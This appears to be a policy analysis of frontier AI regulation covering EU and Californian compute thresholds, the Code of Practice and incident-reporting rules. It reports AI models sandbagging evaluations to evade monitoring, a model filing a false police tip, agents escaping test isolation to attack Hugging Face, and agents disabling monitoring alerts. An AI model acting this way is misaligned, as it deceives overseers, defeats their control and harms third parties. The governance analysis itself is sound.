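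Regulators can demand evidence. Signatories must keep detailed records of their tests, safeguards and main decisions. Their reports must include at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. According to Stan, the Office can also run its own tests, even before a model's release. It has begun asking questions, although Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the Office's requests in August left out some providers with which it was already in close contact.

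The Code is also meant to separate the people who grade a model from the people who want to sell it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a provider should divide the work of overseeing, managing and monitoring risk and checking the results. In the arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development. This may reduce pressure on the person grading the model, but everyone still works for the same company.

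Evidence is more useful for checking whether a company has applied its tiers honestly than for deciding whether a tier begins in the right place. The Code requires "appropriate" criteria with a justification, so the AI Office could reject an absurd threshold. It would find it harder to reject one that was only somewhat lenient, because there is no official threshold to compare it with.

The evidence may also be incomplete. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that outside evaluators once had about five weeks to test a model before release and now sometimes have only five days. Five days is enough time for fewer than three median-length GPT-6 Astra runs on Zero Energy, one after another. Models can also hide their abilities. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI did not find that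 Astra generally behaved this way, but if a model did, a regulator who asked for test results would receive the same misleading scores as the company.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence against the simplest version of the objection. The company gave its own model the highest rating, delayed its release and accepted stricter rules, and a government institute later agreed with the rating. But the rating did not prevent a release, and a reputation for having the most powerful model can attract customers. A harder case would be a company that kept a similar model at High and cited the model's failure on all of Irregular's elite challenges. That argument would have some merit, and the regulator would have to decide for itself how much hacking ability is too much.

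Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that the AI Office can compare their choices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Either would make questionable decisions easier to find, but the AI Office would still lack a common scale for comparing models' capabilities. It would have one if every provider had to report results from the same independent tests. The AI Office could then see when two companies had put equally capable models in different tiers, and ask the one that chose the less strict tier to explain why.

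## Moving the threshold as the whole field advances

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 and set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, probably to capture the most advanced models of the time. The threshold has not changed since, but developers have trained models with far more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly twice the threshold. By its estimate, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 46 times as much compute as the threshold.

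According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, as developers bought more chips, used faster ones and trained for longer. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, the largest models would exceed it about a year and a half later by the same factor as they had exceeded the old one.

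At the same rate, compute grows by a factor of 64 to 125 in three years. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's bill, cites a similar projection of roughly hundredfold growth between 2023 and 2026. If that growth has continued, a threshold would now have to be close to 10^27 FLOP to keep the same position relative to the leading models.

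### How many models qualify

In its latest count, Epoch AI found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might be above it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. Of the 33, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only Grok-3 is clearly above 10^26. Epoch's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but the likely range starts at 5 × 10^25.

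Forecasts of how many models will be trained with more than 10^25 FLOP vary widely. Erben and colleagues made forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and the figures across all their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. A small office could examine 25 models with some care, but could do little more than process the paperwork for 2,007.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a more useful forecast for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It compares the total number of models above that threshold with the number released each year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run.

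| Scenario | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | New models near the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment levels off | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

If past trends continue, the total number of models above a fixed threshold will grow almost eightfold in three years, while the number of new models near the largest training run will grow by only about 11% a year. A regulator that never moves its threshold will therefore have a rapidly growing workload, even if only a handful of companies are competing for the lead.

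These forecasts probably understate the legal workload, because Epoch counts only models that meet its notability criteria and treats versions built on the same training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model. The undercount grows as a threshold falls behind the leading models. In 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable.

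### Reasons to lower the number and reasons to raise it

The main reason to lower the threshold is that developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so they need less compute to reach the same ability. A model trained today with just under 10^25 FLOP can do more than one trained with the same amount of compute in 2023.

Nobody has a firm figure for how fast this is happening among the newest models because the experiments needed to measure it are prohibitively expensive at that scale, as Erben and colleagues explain. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would then take about 4 × 10^23 in December 2026. To keep capturing that ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about that level, only a little above the 10^23 FLOP that it uses to identify ordinary general-purpose models.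 Keeping pace with the largest training runs would instead require a threshold near 10^27, about 2,700 times higher than the lowered one.

Epoch AI's data include a possible example of this effect. Epoch checked a method for estimating training compute from test scores by applying it to models whose compute was already known. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. The method's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this result could be an error, but it illustrates how a more efficient developer could match models above the threshold while staying below it.

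There are also reasons to raise the threshold. One is that society adapts. A model that can find flaws in widely used software is most dangerous when it first appears, before defenders have used similar models to find and repair the same flaws. Adaptation is slower for some dangers than others, since a software company can send out a repair overnight but a new vaccine takes much longer. A regulator should therefore have evidence that defences have improved before raising the threshold for this reason. Erben and colleagues suggest using the results of risk assessments. If models just above the threshold consistently pose little risk, the threshold is probably too low.

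Another reason is the regulator's limited capacity. The AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people in autumn 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If all of them worked only on examining models, the unit could assign two people to each model if there were 20, but each person would have to cover five models if there were 200.

The Commission spokesman who commented on DeepSeek's efficiency to Pinsent Masons in 2025 also said many models were probably above the threshold. He wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold over time and add capability benchmarks, but did not say whether the threshold should rise or fall.

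Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If regulators want early warning of new dangers, they need to see the first models to reach each new level of ability, so the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs. If they want to supervise every model that has a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as developers need less compute to produce that ability.

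Erben and colleagues would use the threshold for early warning, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would rely on other rules when older abilities spread to cheaper models. They think a regulator should lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would also cover many old and harmless models. On Epoch's list from mid-2025, their proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered Grok-3, possibly Claude Opus 4, and up to eight other models that have no numerical estimate of training compute. If Epoch's middle forecast is right, it would cover about 30 models by the start of 2027.

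Their choice makes sense for a compute threshold. Lowering the EU number to 4 × 10^23 FLOP could bring in hundreds of models, most of which could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. But a higher threshold also leaves more of the efficient models below it, and their providers don't have to notify anyone. The Commission would then depend more on its power to designate individual models, and it has not made designation a priority.

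### When an older model leaves the class

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission's 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, explains that this means the most advanced models "at any given point in time". It adds that the models in the systemic-risk class may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts.

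Suppose a company releases a model in 2024 that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and gives an amateur useful help with making a known pathogen. By 2027 the best models are far more capable, and the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26. The Act no longer presumes that the 2024 model has high-impact capabilities. Unless the Commission classifies the model in some other way, its provider no longer has the duties in Article 55, even though the model gives the amateur the same help as before. If the provider released the model under a free and open-source licence, it may also regain an exemption from some documentation duties.

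This effect would be large if the Commission adopted 10^26 FLOP. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list, 23 or 24 would probably lose the presumption, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. According to the European Commission, providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A higher threshold adopted before that deadline might therefore free some providers from compliance work they had not yet finished, or perhaps even started.

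Ending supervision of older models can be reasonable if attackers can get the same help from a better model, because they then gain little from the old one and supervising it prevents little harm. But if the newer model's developer blocks questions about pathogens while anyone can download the older model and remove its safeguards, attackers will choose the older model. It may also cost less to run than it did in 2024, so more people could use it.

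An absolute standard would instead set a fixed level of danger. For example, a law could cover any model that gives an amateur meaningful help with a known biological weapon, much as some developers define their own risk tiers. The 2024 model would stay in the class even after competitors released more capable models. Its provider would keep its duties until better defences made the model's help useless.

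The weakness of an absolute standard is that the class keeps growing, because developers can reach the fixed level with less compute each year. Eventually a student might reach it on rented chips. If most new models eventually met the standard, a small regulator could no longer use the class to decide which models to examine first. The regulator would also need a reliable test of the dangerous ability, whereas a developer can calculate compute before training.

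The two standards suit different duties. A full evaluation with outside testers is most informative for the newest models, so a threshold that rises with the largest training runs is a good way to decide which models need one. Incident reporting and protection against theft remain useful as long as a model can do serious harm, so they should depend on an absolute standard. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to set different thresholds for these duties. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is only a partial solution, because it also depends on comparing a model's capabilities or impact with those of the most advanced models.

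### Ways to keep the threshold current

Erben and colleagues describe a method that automatically sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 models with compute estimates would have exceeded it. If past trends continue, this method would capture about 11 new models in 2030, few enough for even a small team to examine.

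But a single company could then change everyone else's duties. If one developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26 and even Grok-3 would leave the class. Companies would also have a reason to time or exaggerate their announcements, and a developer planning a model could not be sure which duties would apply when the model was finished. Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend across several leading models, which is harder for one company to influence, but regulators would have to estimate that trend from figures that many companies don't publish. Neither version accounts for better algorithms.

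Regular reviews would be easier to plan around. Erben and colleagues recommend holding one every six months, with advice from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Since the compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles every six months, each review would have to allow for a doubling before the next one. A threshold set at 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 would reach 4 × 10^26 in January 2028 if it followed this trend.

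Because training typically takes two to six months, Erben and colleagues also propose that the regulator publish a range for future thresholds, so that companies can plan. This matters most if the threshold might fall, because a company halfway through training may suddenly have to set up an evaluation programme. The main disadvantage of fixed dates is that companies can exploit them. A developer with a model at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in June might wait until July to release it if it expected the threshold to rise to 2 × 10^26 that month.

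A permanent expert body could respond at any time, for instance after a sudden breakthrough in training methods. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this arrangement because the body's staff would build up experience rather than start afresh every six months. Regulators could also combine it with the six-monthly reviews. However, a permanent body would make the rules less predictable, and staff monitoring the threshold would have less time to examine the models above it. For an office as small as the EU's, a fixed review with an emergency procedure seems more realistic.

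Capability benchmarks would measure what regulators care about. A 2025 industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, describes capability tests as the best measure in principle. It still favours compute as the main measure for now, because benchmarks quickly become too easy and developers often replace them. Once every leading model scores 97% or 98% on a test, the test can't show which one is more dangerous. A benchmark threshold therefore needs regular revision too, and revising it is difficult because results on old and new tests are hard to compare.

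The paper proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. This would help a company whose model used a lot of compute but turned out mediocre. But the rule would be a bad one if companies could choose whichever measure kept their model out of the class. A safer version would use compute to decide which companies have to report and capability tests to decide which ones keep the heavier duties.

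Legislators can also apply the rules to developers. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 companies, and OpenAI made eight of them. If a law covers the company, the regulator doesn't have to decide whether each new version is a separate model. The number of companies it supervises should also grow much more slowly than the number of models. The law can also require a company to manage risks that arise before it has a finished model to classify.

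California's SB 53 does this only in part, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or has started training, a model intended to use more than 10^26 operations. The fullest duties also depend on the revenue test, which is set at $500 million, up from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That test will keep the number of fully regulated companies small even if hundreds of models pass 10^26 operations. But it misses a small company that has trained an unusually efficient and dangerous model, so a law based on developers still needs some way to cover individual models.

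### Who can change the number in the EU

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission itself says it "must" update the threshold when necessary, but the Act sets no date or formula for deciding when that is.

The article also leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because each operation achieves more. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because large training runs become cheaper and more models pass the threshold. The European Commission has also said it could introduce additional thresholds. These might help it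 prioritize models, but they would not by themselves create a lighter set of duties, because the Act has only one set for all models with systemic risk.

Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. France may care because, by Epoch AI's estimates, two models by the French company Mistral took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from both. The industry position paper asked for a threshold of 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025.

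Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent researcher who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut it. Industry is therefore not alone in having a reason to raise the threshold, since people who want stricter supervision of the most powerful models may also want regulators to spend less time on weak ones.

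The Commission has moved slowly on the compute threshold. It planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader effort to simplify digital rules. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of additional models would probably pass the threshold within months.

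The European Parliament and Council focused on other matters when they amended the Act that July. By early December, four months after enforcement began, the Commission had apparently not announced a new threshold.

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP for now lets the AI Office receive notifications about a wide range of models and learn which ones deserve attention. Raising it before the Office has experience of enforcement would deprive the Office of much of that information. But while the Commission waits, a provider whose older model might soon leave the class doesn't know whether to pay for a full evaluation before August 2027. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the threshold it expects to use and the date on which it will decide.

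### California's yearly review

In California only the legislature can change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill. The law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review recent evidence each year and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

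The department can recommend raising the threshold because more models now exceed 10^26 operations, or lowering it because smaller models have become more capable. It can also recommend replacing compute with another measure. Until the legislature acts, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model no matter how old it is, because California's definition doesn't depend on how it compares with newer models.

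California's department must review the threshold every year, whereas Article 51(3) sets no deadline for the Commission. Unlike the Commission, however, the department can only recommend a change and must leave the decision to the legislature. Elected legislators are arguably the right people to decide how many companies a law should cover, but the process is slow for a number that goes out of date so quickly. If the department recommended a new threshold in January 2027 and the change took effect a year later, the largest training runs could have grown four- to fivefold in the meantime.

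## Classifying an incident after it happens

Thresholds and tests classify a model by the harm it might do. After an incident, regulators also have to classify the event, because its class determines whether the company must report it and how quickly. These reports can reveal dangers that testing missed, but only if the definition of a reportable incident covers the events that expose them.

### From hazard to disaster

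The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, grades events on a scale in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The examples below apply the scale to hospital software that recommends drug doses.

| OECD term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident | A nurse notices a dose that would have made a patient ill |
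| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | A nurse notices a dose that would have killed a patient |
| AI incident | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | The patient falls ill |
| Serious AI incident | Death or comparably serious harm | The patient dies |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its ability to cope | So many patients fall ill that the region's hospitals can't treat them |

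The OECD scale imposes no duties. Laws that do impose them usually cover only part of it, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found when they compared definitions. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
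- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The nurse who catches a fatal dose has prevented a serious incident, so the Act requires no report.

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
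- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour don't count.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The European and American definitions each cover some incidents that the other does not. If a chatbot malfunctions and gives medical advice that kills one user, the death can be a serious incident in the EU but is probably not a critical safety incident in California, because nobody lost control of the model. If a model deceives its developer's monitoring system and nobody is hurt, California may require a report when the AI Act does not.

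### When the clock starts

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No fixed period |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The provider learns that its model was involved |
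| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |

The Code's deadlines apply to the first report. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

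Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that it lost control of a frontier model and that someone died as a result, but that the danger has passed. Its report is due in New York by 4 March, under the Code by 11 March and in California by 16 March.

The 15-day reporting deadline for high-risk systems is an upper limit, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

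A company that monitors its models badly may get more time to report an incident than one that monitors them well, because the reporting deadline usually starts only when the company learns of the incident. New York's standard of reasonable belief keeps a developer from waiting until it is certain, but doesn't require it to look for incidents. Outsiders often notice an incident before the company does. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

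### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

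The event did not spread beyond one police force, and deleting the tip would undo most of its effects. The police lost a little time at most. But if a detective had believed the tip, an innocent person might have been questioned about a murder, which would be harder to undo. The event was therefore a hazard on the OECD scale.

Probably no law required Anthropic to report the incident. Nobody died or suffered serious harm. The model deceived the police, but California's clause on deception covers only a model that deceives its developer. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and if its training took no more than 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier model under California law. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

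Two months is about four times California's ordinary 15-day deadline. But even if the tip had been reportable, the 15 days would have started when Anthropic discovered it, so the law would not have penalised Anthropic for the time it took to notice.

A small change in the facts could bring such an event within the EU's definition of a serious incident. If a model sent a Paris police site a false tip naming a living person, the tip might breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The tip could then qualify even if the police ignored it.

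Anthropic called the impact of its models' unintended actions minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was a sensible response to a hazard, since another false tip might reach a detective. Other developers could have taken the same precaution earlier if they had known about the tip in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second event also happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Stan described the break-in as the first documented case of an autonomous agent leaving its test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

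METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them later took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, and that OpenAI accepted METR's figure. The newspaper says the attack lasted six days, while California's attorney general says it lasted about two and a half.

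The known spread was limited. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The harm could have spread much further if the agents had altered a popular model, because many companies build products on models they download from Hugging Face.

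Only some of the harm is reversible. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes four questions about reversibility: whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and a company can rebuild affected systems. But nobody can undo the exposure of the five datasets, so any confidential information in them may have permanently lost its protection. The main victims were Hugging Face and the datasets' owners, and none of the public accounts mentions an injury.

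### Which duty applied to the break-in

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That is probably right, because the agents apparently injured nobody and the damage was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. Under the statutory wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, although Gluck's comparison also lists loss of property, which might have covered the datasets.

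KQED also reads SB 53 too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's. The exclusion applies only to the clause on deception, and it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Deceiving Hugging Face alone would not meet the clause, but if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI might have had to report the incident even though it happened during an evaluation.

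A later discovery may come closer to that clause. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The EU's rules fit better, but OpenAI could still dispute them. The AI Act's definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, so the Commission would have to argue that the break-in seriously harmed property or breached fundamental rights. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

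OpenAI could also dispute which model was responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers such models. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and was OpenAI's flagship model at the time.

The Code's five-day reporting period also depends on the date of discovery. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its own role on 21 July. If OpenAI first connected the attack to its tests on 16 July, the five days would have ended on the day of its announcement. A public blog post would not by itself have satisfied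 a duty to report to the AI Office.

| Definition | False tip in Philadelphia | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| OECD scale | Hazard | Incident |
| AI Act, serious incident | No | Arguable |
| Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | No | Probably, if the Code covers the models involved |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | No | Probably not, unless the clause on deception applies |
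| AI Incident Database, a public record | Yes, as a near harm | Yes |

### The response in Brussels and the American states

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao's (2026) report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. OpenAI had told Bloomberg that it was in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED did not name them in its account of that statement.

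The break-in became public about two weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so in July the AI Office could ask OpenAI for an explanation but could not fine it for refusing.

American states used their general powers. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

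California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents had carried out similar attacks elsewhere, including on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

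The complaint's caption cites California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, the state's AI law. This is consistent with KQED's view that the break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, but doesn't prove it. Nuisance law doesn't have SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the state can argue that OpenAI's testing endangers the public without first showing that a catastrophe occurred.

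California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, and the court order would probably matter far more to OpenAI.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the break-in. The problem may be common, but that is also a reason to want every lab to report it.

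### Near misses and harm that accumulates

Few rules require companies to report near misses, a gap Schwab and colleagues also found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that even when an incident in the EU must be reported, reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten incidents and found that current laws often depend on confirmed harm, even when the developer can't see it. If a model gives a user serious help with a biological weapon, the developer may see the conversation but not what the user does next. Public health law addresses this problem by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues would treat help with biological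 weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control in the same way.

A broad duty to report near misses would require a report each time a safeguard blocked a dangerous request. This happens all the time, and a regulator would learn little from the reports. A narrower duty could cover events in which a safeguard failed and only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. Under that test, Anthropic would have had to report the Philadelphia tip, but not a tip that its own software had stopped. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already treats coverage of near misses as a separate criterion when it assesses countries' reporting systems.

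Classifying incidents one at a time also misses small harms that accumulate. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues judge that a single image might rate only two or three on a five-point severity scale, while the images together rate four or five. EU rules already require financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause, and AI regulators could copy this requirement.

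Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the estimate doesn't show that the chatbot caused them. A duty to report every case would produce a constant stream of reports. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud, and reporting abnormal changes. If the usual rate were 7 users in 10,000 and a new version of the chatbot raised it to 12, the provider would report the increase.

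### Whether an incident should change a model's class

An incident triggers a new risk assessment under the Code, but it rarely changes a model's legal class. This is because the EU has no class above systemic risk, and California classifies models by training compute alone. EU law also treats past harm inconsistently. The Commission must consider it when adding a use to the high-risk list, but incidents are not among the seven criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk.

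The case for reclassification is that an incident can reveal an ability that tests missed. If a model below the EU's compute threshold broke into a well-defended company, the Commission would have good reason to consider designating it. The break-in would be better evidence of what the model can do under real conditions than its parameter count.

Incident counts would be a poor basis for classification, because popular models have more incidents. Suppose one model causes 50 incidents in 500 million conversations and another causes five in a million. The second causes a tenth as many incidents, but at 50 times the rate. Severity also matters, since one successful attack on a hospital may reveal more about a model's risk than a thousand rude replies would.

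Automatic reclassification would also discourage companies from reporting. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control is now part of a lawsuit against it, and other developers have probably noticed. Aviation regulators investigate near misses under a no-blame principle, so that pilots and airlines have less reason to hide them. AI regulators could similarly protect prompt and honest reports while still punishing concealment.

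A better rule would require prompt reassessment after every serious incident or near miss, and a change of class only if the event revealed a danger the earlier classification had not accounted for. The Philadelphia tip would not meet that test, because submitting a web form takes no unusual ability. The problem was that Anthropic let a model act on a real website and took two months to detect and report what it had done.

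The Hugging Face break-in revealed both a dangerous ability and a failure of supervision. Moving the model to a higher class would address only the ability, and OpenAI could repeat the failure with its next model. Regulators therefore also need the power to impose duties on the developer, such as independent checks of its monitoring before it resumes similar tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Such an investigation could establish whether the model, the test environment or the company's supervision needs to change.
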